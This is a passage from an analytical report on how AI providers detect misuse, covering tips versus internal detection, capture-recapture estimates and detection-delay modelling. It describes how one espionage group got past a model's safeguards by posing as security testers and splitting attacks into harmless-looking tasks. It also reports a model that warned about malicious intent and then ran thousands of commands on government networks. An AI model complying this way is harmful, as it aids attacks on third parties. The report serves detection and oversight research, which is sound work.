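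Published cases could be biased towards either source. Providers have two reasons to favour publishing cases they found themselves. A provider benefits from looking vigilant, since customers and regulators want to know that it can find misuse without help. A case that began with a tip may also prompt awkward questions about why the provider's own systems missed the account.

But some informants publish their findings themselves. All Eyes on Wagner had already told its readers about its Central African tip, so it would have been conspicuous if Anthropic had left that case out. Tips from journalists and research groups may therefore appear in threat reports more often than tips from banks or intelligence agencies, which rarely publish what they know.

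In its surveillance chapter, Anthropic admits that Claude refused one request from Chinese security officials but complied when they tried again, and that in another case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. A company that reports such failures is less likely to be hiding tips out of embarrassment. But this doesn't show that its list is complete, and Anthropic gives no source for any of the ten surveillance cases.

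The overall share of cases found through tips also depends on which types of misuse a provider reports. Outsiders can see fake news sites and scam messages, but they can rarely watch someone write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic says that governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, which usually means after someone has built something. If a provider published more weapons cases and fewer influence operations one year, the share found through tips would probably fall even if its detection had not improved. Comparisons between years or providers should therefore stay within one type of misuse. Only Anthropic's influence operations have enough cases with a stated source for such a comparison, and nine cases is still a small sample.

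### Estimating how much both sources missed

Even a complete record of discovered misuse would leave out the misuse that nobody found. Ecologists have a similar problem when estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. Researchers can also apply this method, called capture-recapture, to two lists of misuse cases.

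Suppose a provider finds 60 cases internally in a year. Outsiders report 20 cases, and the provider had already found 12 of them on its own. The outsiders' list serves as a test of the internal systems, which caught 12 of the 20, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all misuse, then the 60 internal cases are 60% of the total:

total = internal × outside / both = 60 × 20 / 12 = 100

| | Reported from outside | Not reported | Total |
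|---|---|---|---|
| Found internally | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not found internally | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The provider and the outsiders together know of 68 cases (12 + 48 + 8). The remaining 32 are an estimate of how many cases both missed. The 60% is also an estimate of the internal systems' recall.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the 12 cases in both lists. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers, Chapman's estimator, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

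total = (61 × 21 / 13) − 1 ≈ 98

The approximate 95% interval for the estimated total runs from 69 to 126 cases. Since the two lists contain 68, the number missed could be from 1 to 58. A provider that reported missing "about 32 cases" would be claiming far more precision than the data allow.

That interval also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, some operations are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 200 operations, of which 100 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Internal detection finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, for a total of 60. Outsiders find a fifth of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, for a total of 20. If the two sources are independent among the easy operations, ten cases appear on both lists. The formula then gives 60 × 20 / 10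 = 120 operations instead of 200. The estimate is too low because outsiders found only easy operations, and internal detection catches 50% of those but only 30% of all operations.

When the same cases tend to be on both lists, the estimate of the total is too low. Sharing information has the same effect. Anthropic often passes technical details of an operation to other companies after it bans the accounts. If a platform uses those details to find the same operation and reports it back, both companies will wrongly appear to have found it independently.

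The estimate is too high when a case on one list is less likely to be on the other. A provider may ban an account while the operator is still preparing, which leaves outsiders nothing to see. In the example with 100 real cases, if early bans keep outsiders from noticing six of the 12 that would have been on both lists, outsiders report 14 cases, and only six overlap. The formula then gives 60 × 14 / 6 = 140, so good early detection makes the provider appear to miss more cases than it does.

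Real providers probably face both problems at once, and two lists can't show which is larger. Dividing the outside reports into separate lists, such as one from social media platforms and one from security firms, would help a little. If the platforms' cases appeared on the security firms' list far more often than chance predicts, the analyst would know that some operations were easier to find. But the estimate would still miss any group of operations that no source ever sees.

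Nobody can do this calculation with published reports, because they don't show the overlap. Anthropic's nine influence cases were seven internal discoveries, two tips and no mixed cases, so the basic formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version would give a total of 23, but that number would be meaningless, because the lack of mixed cases doesn't show that the two sources never found the same operation. Anthropic explains how it first found each case and has no reason to add that someone else reported the same account a week later.

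Matching the lists would also be difficult, since companies give the same actor different names and see different parts of its work. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. It made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. A provider can check its own records more easily, by looking up the account named in a tip to see whether anyone had already flagged it.

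## Dated cases and where the time went

Calculating how long a provider took to discover misuse requires knowing when the misuse began and when the provider discovered it. Providers rarely publish both dates, and none of the 44 cases in Anthropic's September 2026 collection includes exact days for both. Some cases include partial dates, such as the month an operation started or an election it tried to influence. These are often enough to calculate the longest or shortest possible delay.

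### Finding the limits of a delay

The easiest event to place in time is the ban, because Anthropic says it disrupted all the activity in the collection between December 2025 and August 2026. The earliest possible ban was therefore on December 1 and the latest on August 31. Any clue about the onset then gives a limit:

shortest possible time = earliest possible ban − latest possible onset

longest possible time = latest possible ban − earliest possible onset

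Both formulas measure the time from onset to ban, which is the detection delay plus the action delay. The longest possible total is also an upper limit on each delay, but the shortest possible total doesn't set a minimum for either one. If the whole process took at least 60 days, detection could have taken 59 of them or only one.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova was among the people who used Claude to supply Russian state media. Anthropic reports that this person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. If the editor was already using Claude for this work, as Anthropic's account implies, the misuse began no later than election day. The ban came no earlier than December 1, at least 64 days after the misuse began.

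A Sputnik Africa post that exactly matched Claude's text suggests that the true figure is higher than 64 days. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and dividing the ID by 2²² gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. This post's ID gives a date of February 28, 2026. News is usually published soon after it is written, so the account that produced the text was probably still open in late February. If Anthropic banned all four accounts in the case at about the same time, the Moldovan editor had at least 153 days before the ban. Anthropic does not say whether it did, so 64 days is the safer figure.

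Anthropic could have discovered the editor's account in October and spent the following weeks tracing where the articles went, so detection did not necessarily take two months.

Anthropic says the developers of the Russian drone-swarm project started the operation in mid-May 2026, and it had stopped them by the end of August, so detection and the ban that followed took at most about 15 weeks in total. The developers had created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, but counting from those dates would add several months of ordinary freelance work to the delay.

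Anthropic found both operations itself. It took at least 64 days to stop the one in the editor's case and at most about 108 days to stop the one in the drone case. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell which it stopped faster.

### Dates that are easy to misread

Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", the day the French agency LKM's sites published near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda. It banned the account in December at the earliest, at least 81 days later.

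Anthropic's sentence doesn't make clear when its investigators noticed the articles. If they noticed them on the day they appeared, September 11, the company took at least 81 days to find the account, confirm the misuse and act. But the investigators may have found the articles months later and worked out when they had appeared, in which case most of the 81 days could have passed before anyone was looking. A provider would fix the first problem by investigating faster and the second by improving its detection.

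Other dates in the collection look like the start or length of an operation but aren't.

| Date in the collection | Tempting conclusion | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The Malaysian platform's fake news site got its domain on May 10, 2026 | The operation began that day | The operators may have started building the platform with Claude earlier |
| Accounts on X ran a coordinated campaign for the UAE-linked operation on June 4, 2026 | Anthropic stopped the operation within three months | The operator used Claude across hundreds of sessions, which may have begun long before |
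| The Chinese dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas over two weeks in April 2026 | The fraud lasted two weeks | Anthropic counted the personas over two weeks and doesn't say when the apps started |
| Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days | Anthropic stopped the relay after ten days | The ten days describe one instance of a campaign that Anthropic observed from May to July |

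A domain registration or a burst of posts can still help date a ban. Anthropic describes the Malaysian site as part of the operation it removed, so the ban probably came after May 10. That date doesn't reliably limit how long the delay was, because the operators could have been using Claude for a week or a year by then.

### The two influence operations that began with tips

Neither the Central African nor the Kenyan operation has a published start date. Anthropic also gives no date for either tip, so nobody outside the companies can compare the detection delays in these cases with those in the seven Anthropic found internally.

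In the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner obtained invoices for the subscriptions from April and May 2026. These could have been renewals, so the operator may have started using Claude much earlier. A tip that included a May invoice could not have reached Anthropic before May 1, and Anthropic had removed the account by August 31, so checking the tip, finding the account and banning it took at most 122 days. OpenAI had suspended its accounts by the time the investigators published their article in July, so it took at most 91 days.

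These limits are loose, because the tip may have arrived in late June and either company may have acted within days of receiving it. All Eyes on Wagner could settle the question for both companies by publishing the date it wrote to them.

Kenya's Ministry of Energy (2026) reported in *MINISTRY OF ENERGY WITHDRAWS PROPOSED RETAIL ELECTRICITY TARIFF* that the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, had stopped a proposed rise in electricity prices on June 3. Some of the operator's Kenyan posts praised him for this, so Claude probably wrote them on or after that day. Anthropic had banned the account by August 31, at most 89 days later.

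That limit covers only the posts about electricity. The same operator also attacked the opposition and promoted shops, and may have started either activity before June. If the attacks on the opposition came before the electricity posts, the political operation began earlier and the delay was longer.

Some of the delay may also have occurred at OpenAI, which had dealt with this operator at least once before sending the tip. If the operator was already using Claude at that time, a warning then would have alerted Anthropic sooner. The delay at one company can therefore depend on when another decides to share a case.

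### An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected

Anthropic has published much more about GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that tried to break into roughly 30 organisations in 2025. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

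The group got past Claude's training by posing as employees of security firms who were testing a client's defences. Its software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. This gave the attackers enough time to start their campaign, but Anthropic says the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic has described what happened in mid-September in two ways. In the full report, it says it detected a sophisticated espionage operation. In the shorter announcement of November 13, it says it detected suspicious activity and worked out what it was through a later investigation. By the second description, mid-September is the date of the first signal, and Anthropic discovered the operation later.

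Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so the ten days include both the rest of the detection delay and the action delay. Both delays were short for an operation with so many targets.

The date the campaign started is missing. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, dates the campaign to September 2025, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's own account, so it isn't independent evidence of when the attack started. September may only be the month in which Anthropic detected the campaign. If the attackers had started on September 1, Anthropic would have noticed them after about two weeks.

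Even ten days is a long time for an attack this fast. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness in a target's systems, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and human review took five to 20 minutes. Together these steps take about three to ten and a half hours, not counting the work of moving through the network between them. An account that stayed open for all ten days would have had time to repeat them more than 20 times, even at the slower pace.

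Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down before Anthropic stopped them.

### A theft of Mexican government data that an outsider found

An outside firm, Israel's Gambit Security, discovered the next large hacking case to become public. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) summarises Gambit's finding that one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of commercial AI models and reached tax records, patient files and electoral systems. Gambit learned of the breaches after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026), the attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including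 records on 195 million people.

Those figures rest mainly on Gambit's research. Some of the organisations named have denied there was a breach, according to *Claude Code Mexico Breach*, a blog post by Xcitium, another security company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025, probably late in the month | The attacker begins using Claude against Mexican agencies |
| About a month later | The activity ends, according to early reports |
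| Mid-February 2026 | The activity ends, according to later reports |
| Unknown, but by February 25 | Anthropic investigates Gambit's claims and bans the accounts |
| February 24 or 25 | Gambit publishes its findings |
| April 10 | Gambit publishes a technical report |

The two end dates come from different stages of Gambit's work. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a news story from February 25, reported that the activity lasted roughly a month. By April, after the technical report, the campaign was reported to have run until mid-February. Later accounts still disagree about the start. Check Point puts it in late December, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a campaign of two and a half months, which would put the start near the beginning of December.

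Anthropic's ban came about six and a half to 12 weeks after the attacker began, though this range depends on the later end date. The lower figure is at least 46 days, if the attacker began on December 31 and was still using Claude on February 15. The upper figure is 86 days, if the attacker began on December 1 and Anthropic banned the accounts on February 25. If the attacker had finished with Claude by late January, the ban may have come after the theft was over.

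The case counts as an outside tip to Anthropic. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a news report in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* saying that the company investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. That order suggests that Anthropic first learned of the misuse from Gambit.

OpenAI's part is harder to classify. It told reporters that it had identified the attacker's attempts to misuse its models and banned the accounts, and that it valued Gambit's outreach. OpenAI may have found the attempts before it heard from Gambit, or by following up on the firm's information. Under the coding rules used for threat reports, the source of OpenAI's case is "not stated".

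According to Gambit's researchers, Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. There is no sign that the warning reached anyone at Anthropic. A model's objection can be a provider's first sign of misuse only if the provider records it and a person or another system follows it up. If this one had led to a review in the first week, Anthropic could have discovered the attack well before the end of January.

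The attack also began within seven weeks of Anthropic's November report, in which the company said it had improved its classifiers for hacking and was building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other attacks these changes caught in those weeks, so one missed case does not show that the changes failed.

The pace of the two campaigns may help explain why Anthropic detected one and not the other. At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests a second. Suppose a detector raises an alarm after 5,000 suspicious commands from one actor. An actor who sends two a second would trigger it in about 42 minutes, while an actor who sends 100 a day would take 50 days. A detector that responds to sustained activity will therefore tend to find large, fast operations first, and a patient attacker with a few targets may finish before triggering it.

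Anthropic's September collection leaves out the Mexican case, although the ban fell within the period it covers. Anthropic names no source for any of the six hacking cases in the collection. Including the Mexican case would have raised the number of tip-led cases from two to three. It is probably the most damaging of the three, so the count of published cases understates how much the company has learned from outsiders about serious hacking.

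### What happens during the delay

Operations do their damage at different speeds, so a week's delay can be harmless in one case, while in another the damage happens too fast for a shorter delay to help. Some of the fastest operations in Anthropic's September collection came from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

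A provider that takes a day to discover such an attack is too late to protect the first victim but may still protect the others. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days, using much the same method each time. If the attacks were evenly spaced, discovering and banning the attacker at the end of the first day would have spared about 22 of them.

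In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used stolen API keys for about a month to target 42 organisations connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. At an even pace, that is one new breach roughly every two days, so a ban after two weeks instead of four would have prevented about seven. Attackers don't work at an even pace, though, and this one may have reached the easiest targets first, in which case an early ban would have helped less.

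Stolen keys also lengthen this kind of delay. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with the legitimate owners' requests. An investigator who looked at one key would have seen mostly normal business traffic with a few odd requests.

When people use a model to build something, the important date is when they no longer need the model. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, a group developing guided rockets in northern Yemen had already made an offline simulation toolkit, so it could continue part of its work without Claude. A rocket the group test-fired appears to have failed, and within hours its engineers were back on Claude trying to find out why. A ban before that test would have denied them Claude's help with the diagnosis.

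The total delay does not show whether the provider met such a deadline. Suppose two providers each take 40 days to act against a group building weapons software. If the first group finishes its software on day 30 and the second would finish on day 60, only the second provider interrupts the work.

### When the ban does not end the misuse

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts at most 30 days after its classifier blocked the grant application, which looks fast by the usual measures. The operator soon returned, and Anthropic was still banning accounts it linked to the same platform when it published the case on September 10. The first bans came no later than May 31, so the company had kept pursuing the operator for at least 102 days after them, more than three times the longest possible gap between the block and those bans.

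A provider that reports only the first ban would leave out most of that time. It could also publish the date it last saw the actor on its service. The two dates might be almost the same for a single stolen key or a one-time scam, but for a well-funded platform with new identities ready, the second date shows how long the provider's action took to work, or that it has not worked yet.

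## Comparing delays between sources

Comparing average detection delays can mislead readers about tips, even when every date is correct. If a provider published exact dates for every case, readers would probably calculate one average for the cases it found internally and another for those that began with tips. They would often find that the tip cases took longer and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that tips are a slow way to discover misuse.

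Outsiders mostly notice misuse once its output reaches them, so they usually can't report an operation that is still preparing. Internal detection can find a case as early as its first day. The cases left for outsiders to report are therefore ones that internal detection has missed for some time. This is a selection effect, meaning that how cases enter a group affects the group's average.

Outsiders can report misuse only once they can see signs of it, so the misuse they report has usually been going on for longer than the misuse that providers detect internally. Providers would not find out about misuse any sooner if outsiders stopped reporting it.

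### A model with two rates

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose internal detection finds cases at a constant rate of 0.10 a week, or roughly one in ten of the undiscovered cases each week. Tips start only in week 8, when the output becomes visible, and then find cases at a rate of 0.20 a week. All cases are alike, and every case is eventually found.

With a constant rate, the average delay is one divided by the rate. Without tips it would be 1 / 0.10 = 10 weeks.

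To see what tips change, follow 1,000 cases that begin on the same day. For the first eight weeks only internal detection is at work, and the share of cases still undiscovered after t weeks is:

share undiscovered = e^(−0.10 × t)

At week 8 this is e^(−0.8), or 44.9%. Internal detection has therefore found 551 cases and 449 remain. Adding up the undiscovered time of all 1,000 cases over those eight weeks gives:

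1,000 × (1 − e^(−0.8)) / 0.10 ≈ 5,507 case-weeks

The remaining 449 cases took eight weeks each, or about 3,595 case-weeks in total. The other 1,912 case-weeks belong to the 551 cases that internal detection found, so those took 1,912 / 551 ≈ 3.5 weeks on average.

From week 8, both sources detect cases, at a combined rate of 0.30 a week. Cases still undetected at that point last another 3.3 weeks on average (1 / 0.30), for a total of 11.3 weeks. Tips, at a rate of 0.20 a week, find two-thirds of these cases, and internal detection finds the rest.

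| Group | Cases (rounded) | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Found internally before week 8 | 551 | 3.5 weeks |
| Found internally after week 8 | 150 | 11.3 weeks |
| All found internally | 700 | 5.2 weeks |
| Found through tips | 300 | 11.3 weeks |
| All cases | 1,000 | 7.0 weeks |

The internal average is (551 × 3.5 + 150 × 11.3) / 700, or about 5.2 weeks. The overall average is 0.70 × 5.2 + 0.30 × 11.3, or about 7.0 weeks.

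From week 8 onwards, tips find cases at twice the rate of internal detection, even though their average delay is more than twice as long. Tips also cut the overall average delay from ten weeks to seven. Without them, the 449 cases still undetected at week 8 would have lasted 18 weeks on average instead of 11.3.

The cases that internal detection finds after week 8 have an average delay of 11.3 weeks, the same as the tip cases. The whole difference between the two sources comes from the 551 cases that internal detection finds earlier, which nobody outside could have reported. Comparing medians doesn't remove the problem, since the median delay is 4.3 weeks for internal detection and 10.3 weeks for tips.

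The same effect can make a provider's own systems look better than they are. Before the provider accepts tips, the cases it finds internally take ten weeks on average to detect. Afterwards they take 5.2 weeks, even though the detectors are no better, because tips have removed many of the older cases that internal detection would have found late. The provider could accurately report that its average internal detection time had nearly halved, but it would be wrong to conclude that its detectors had improved.

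### When both sources start together

If tips find cases at a rate of 0.20 a week from the first day, the combined rate is 0.30 throughout. The average delay is then 3.3 weeks both for cases found by tips and for cases found internally, even though tips find cases at twice the rate.

This happens because tips account for two-thirds of discoveries at every age, including the first week and the tenth. The two groups therefore contain the same mix of young and old cases, but they differ in size, with 667 cases from tips and 333 from internal detection.

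Losing either source would lengthen the provider's average delay, even though the two sources have equal averages. The delay would rise from 3.3 weeks to ten if the provider stopped accepting tips, and to five if it switched off internal detection.

Internal detection can also have a longer average delay than outside tips. Clustering may need weeks of activity before a pattern is large enough to detect, while a victim may complain on the first day. The gap between the two averages depends heavily on when each source can first pick up a case, as well as on how well it works after that.

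### The cases that are missing

The model assumes that someone eventually finds every case, but in practice some operations end before anyone notices them. Suppose that operations in the original model also stop on their own at a rate of 0.05 a week, and that nobody can find them afterwards. Of the 1,000 cases, internal detection then finds about 552, tips find 172, and 276 are never found.

Internal detection has lost 21% of its cases and tips have lost 43%, because more operations end before outsiders can see them. The 276 missing cases have no discovery date, so they appear in neither average. (A provider that keeps its records can sometimes find an operation after it has ended, and a tip may be what makes it look.)

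Better detection can also make a provider look slower, because its average delay starts to include long-running cases that it used to miss. Suppose a provider has found 90 cases with an average delay of seven weeks. If a new detector then finds ten operations that have each been running for 60 weeks, the average rises to 12.3 weeks.

Recent cases cause another error because the ones that take longest to discover are still missing when the provider writes its report. If the provider in the original model wrote its report 12 weeks after the 1,000 cases began, it would have found about 655 internally and 209 through tips, and about 135 would still be undiscovered. The average delay would be 5.7 weeks instead of 7.0, and tips would account for 24% of discoveries instead of 30%.

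Anthropic's September 2026 collection covers activity the company disrupted up to the end of August. Of the operations that began in July, it can include one that took two weeks to find but not one that will take six months. Any average detection delay calculated from such a collection is therefore too short for recent operations, and the collection probably underestimates how much tips will eventually contribute.

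### Competing risks

Internal detection and outside tips are competing risks, meaning that once one provides the first signal of misuse, the other no longer can. Medical researchers treat causes of death the same way. A patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer, so the average age of people who die of cancer does not measure how dangerous cancer is.

The remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each source at each age:

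rate for a source = cases it found at that age / case-weeks undiscovered at that age

The denominator includes every case that was still undiscovered, whichever source found it later. In the original model, the calculation recovers the true rates.

| Age of the case | Case-weeks undiscovered | Found internally | Internal rate | Found through tips | Tip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before week 8 | 5,507 | 551 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
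| After week 8 | 1,498 | 150 | 0.10 | 300 | 0.20 |

An analyst can also calculate the cumulative incidence, which is the share of all cases that a source has found by a given case age. At 12 weeks, this is about 66% for internal detection and 21% for tips. Unlike the average delay, it reflects how many cases a source finds as well as how early it finds them.

For each case, the analyst needs the dates of onset, first signal and discovery, as well as the source and the type of misuse. If the exact onset is unknown, the analyst can use the earliest and latest possible dates, but the estimate will be less precise. The hardest thing to find out is how long the undiscovered cases have been running, because a provider can't record misuse it doesn't know about. Medical studies avoid this problem by enrolling patients while they are alive.

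Leaving those cases out causes large errors. In the example with a report at 12 weeks, an analyst who counted only the weeks of the 865 discovered cases would calculate a tip rate of 0.41 a week for weeks 8 to 12, instead of the true rate of 0.20.

The simplest correction is to wait and study older operations. If they began two years ago, the provider will already have found most of the ones it will ever find. A provider can also plant test accounts that imitate misuse, so that it knows when the misuse began and can count the accounts that go undetected. However, test accounts measure only the rate of internal detection, because they harm nobody and so give outsiders nothing to report.

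Even with perfect dates, the estimate that delays would average ten weeks without tips assumes that internal detection would have found the tip cases at the usual rate. If those cases were unusually hard to detect internally, the average would be longer than ten weeks, and tips would shorten delays by more than the estimate suggests. Records of which source came first can't be used to check this assumption, because once a tip has exposed a case, nobody can observe when internal detection would have found it. The provider could partly test the assumption by running its detectors on the stored exchanges of accounts it found through tips.

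### Time to detect an intrusion

No AI provider has published data of this kind, but two other fields have counted discoveries by source for many years. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins to computer networks. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the firm identified during 2025 and measures dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a network before detection. Dwell time is close to what this report calls detection delay.

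Mandiant separates internal detection, such as by a security alert or an employee who notices something suspicious, from notification by outsiders, such as the police or a security company. Attackers also announce themselves, usually in a ransom note, and Mandiant counts these notices as external when it divides cases into only two groups.

| How the organisation learned | Share of all intrusions | Median days | Share of ransomware cases | Median days |
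|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal detection | 52% | 9 | 41% | 12 |
| Outside entity | 34% | 26 | 15% | 8 |
| The attacker | 14% | 7 | 44% | 5 |
| All | 100% | 14 | 100% | 9 |

The external median is 25 days with the attackers' notices included and 26 days without them. The difference is small even though attackers sent 29% of all external notices, perhaps because some of them wait before making contact. In one campaign, criminals stole data in August 2025 but did not send their extortion emails until September.

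External notice has been slower than internal detection in every year since 2015, when Mandiant first gave separate figures. That year the medians were 320 days for external notice and 56 for internal detection. The gap has varied widely, and in 2024 it was only one day, with medians of 11 and ten days. In 2025 the external median more than doubled, while the internal median barely changed.

The mix of intrusions probably explains some of that jump. Mandiant cites espionage cases and cases of North Korean IT workers who get jobs under false identities to explain why the overall median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14. Both types of case had a median of 122 days, but Mandiant doesn't say how many began with outside notices. If many did, the external median could have risen even if outsiders were no slower to report the same kind of intrusion.

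In ransomware cases, outside entities were faster than internal detection. Criminals who want a ransom reveal themselves within days, so slow cases are rare whoever finds them. But the eight-day figure for outside entities rests on very few incidents. The firm describes its sample as more than 500,000 hours of investigations, and its published percentages fit a total of 412 intrusions, 54 of them involving ransomware. If those totals are right, outside entities reported about eight of the ransomware cases.

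The gap also varies by region. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the medians were 19 days for internal detection and 21 days for external notice. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, the medians were 7 and 38 days. A global comparison therefore combines regions where the source makes almost no difference with regions where it seems to matter a great deal.

The share of intrusions that organisations detected internally rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. In Mandiant's announcement of the *M-Trends 2026* report, Kutscher (2026) interprets this as better internal visibility. That may be right, but the share would also rise if outside tips came later. In the two-rate model, if tips started in week 12 instead of week 8, internal detection would find 80% of cases instead of 70%, even if it had not improved.

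Mandiant investigated all of these intrusions. An organisation that never learned of an intruder wouldn't have hired the firm, and one that removed an intruder within an hour might not have needed to. The sample therefore leaves out some of the slowest cases and probably some of the fastest internal ones.

Even a known intrusion may have no reliable starting date. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, says that intrusions involving a stealthy backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An investigator with 90 days of logs may be unable to tell how or when the intruder got in. Similarly, if an AI provider deletes exchanges after 30 days and dates the start of misuse from the oldest one left, it will never record a delay of more than 30 days between that start and an outside tip. It will underestimate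 the longest delays the most.

### How long employee fraud lasts

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, studies people who abuse their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

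Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit was the next most common method at 15%, and management review accounted for 13%. The durations below are medians, and the losses come from a table covering 1,044 cases.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months | $66,000 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months | $138,000 |
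| Account reconciliation | 8 months | $163,000 |
| Management review | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Internal audit | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Tip | 12 months | $138,000 |
| External audit | 18 months | $334,000 |
| Notification by the police | 24 months | $500,000 |

Tips were no slower than internal audits. One likely reason is that 55% of tips came from employees of the victim organisation. A colleague may see a false invoice in the first week, so tips and audits can start finding a fraud at about the same time. This doesn't show that they find frauds at the same rate, because sources with very different rates can have the same average delay.

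ACFE calls methods such as surveillance and account reconciliation active, because an organisation uses them to look for fraud. It classes notification by the police as passive. ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster, which matches the ratio of 24 months to six. But active and passive methods probably uncover different frauds. The police may learn of a fraud only after it has grown large and escaped every internal check.

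How long a fraud lasts also varies with its type and with who commits it. Thefts of cash on hand lasted a median of nine months, and financial statement frauds lasted 24. Schemes by ordinary employees lasted eight months, and those by owners and executives lasted 23. A camera over a cash drawer would therefore find mostly short frauds even if it were no better than an auditor, because it doesn't record the accounts that an executive falsifies. In the table, frauds found by automated monitoring and by tips had the same median loss despite a five-month difference in duration, so earlier discovery does not always go with lower losses.

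Another of the association's comparisons is more useful because it includes all the frauds at each kind of organisation, however they came to light. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report them, such as a hotline, and 17 months at those without one. In the two-rate model, the equivalent is comparing seven weeks with ten, instead of 11.3 with 5.2.

The six-month difference does not prove that hotlines work, because organisations with hotlines may also have more auditors, better-trained staff or different kinds of fraud. A stronger test would follow similar organisations before and after they introduced a hotline. Like Mandiant's figures, the survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

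### What carries over to AI providers

An AI provider shouldn't use the delays from either field as a benchmark. A network intruder tries to stay hidden, while a misuser of AI is usually a customer whose requests pass through the provider's systems from the first day. The provider therefore has a better chance than most hacked companies of finding misuse early, if the requests look suspicious.

The two fields also differ in where the harm occurs. A hacked company's own network contains both the evidence and the damage, whereas an AI provider has evidence of preparation for damage that happens elsewhere. The delay before outsiders can see anything is likely to be long for a surveillance platform and short for a scam message. Mandiant's general finding that outside notice is slower probably holds for misuse that needs long preparation, but given its ransomware figures, it may not hold for fast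 crimes.

Notices from the attackers themselves have almost no equivalent in AI misuse, since a scammer has no reason to tell OpenAI about using ChatGPT. The 26-day median for outside entities is therefore a closer match for outside tips than the 25-day figure for all external notices, though neither can be used to predict how long a provider would take to learn of misuse.

The fraud survey's 43% applies even less well to AI providers, because most of its tips come from the offender's colleagues, and an AI provider has no staff working beside its misusers. The nearest equivalent is a worker inside a scam compound, who may be unable to report anything safely. About a third of the survey's tips come from outside the organisation, and these account for roughly 15% of all the frauds.

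AI providers can adapt the method of comparing organisations with and without hotlines. A provider that opens a new channel for tips could compare the delay for all cases of one type before and after the change, as long as it allows enough time for slow cases to surface. It should not judge the channel by the average age of the cases that come through it.

### What is known about AI misuse

Internal detection can find misuse sooner than outside tips when the harmful work begins as a conversation with the model and takes time to reach anyone else, as with weapons design or a surveillance platform still in its pilot stage. In these cases almost no tips arrive at first, so a provider that waits for them will almost certainly discover the misuse late.

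Seeing a user's activity first doesn't guarantee that the provider will discover misuse first. For a lone user whose requests resemble ordinary programming, the internal detection rate may also be close to zero, and an outsider who learns the user's name could easily discover the misuse sooner.

Providers can't observe some misuse internally, such as what people do with a downloaded model or on a competitor's service. The average delay for internal detection excludes these cases, so it can't show how well a provider would detect misuse without tips.

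Published reports contain far too little data to estimate rates for either source. Even for the best-dated cases, the time from the start of misuse to the ban can only be narrowed to a wide range, and the ranges for cases found through outside tips overlap with those for cases found internally.

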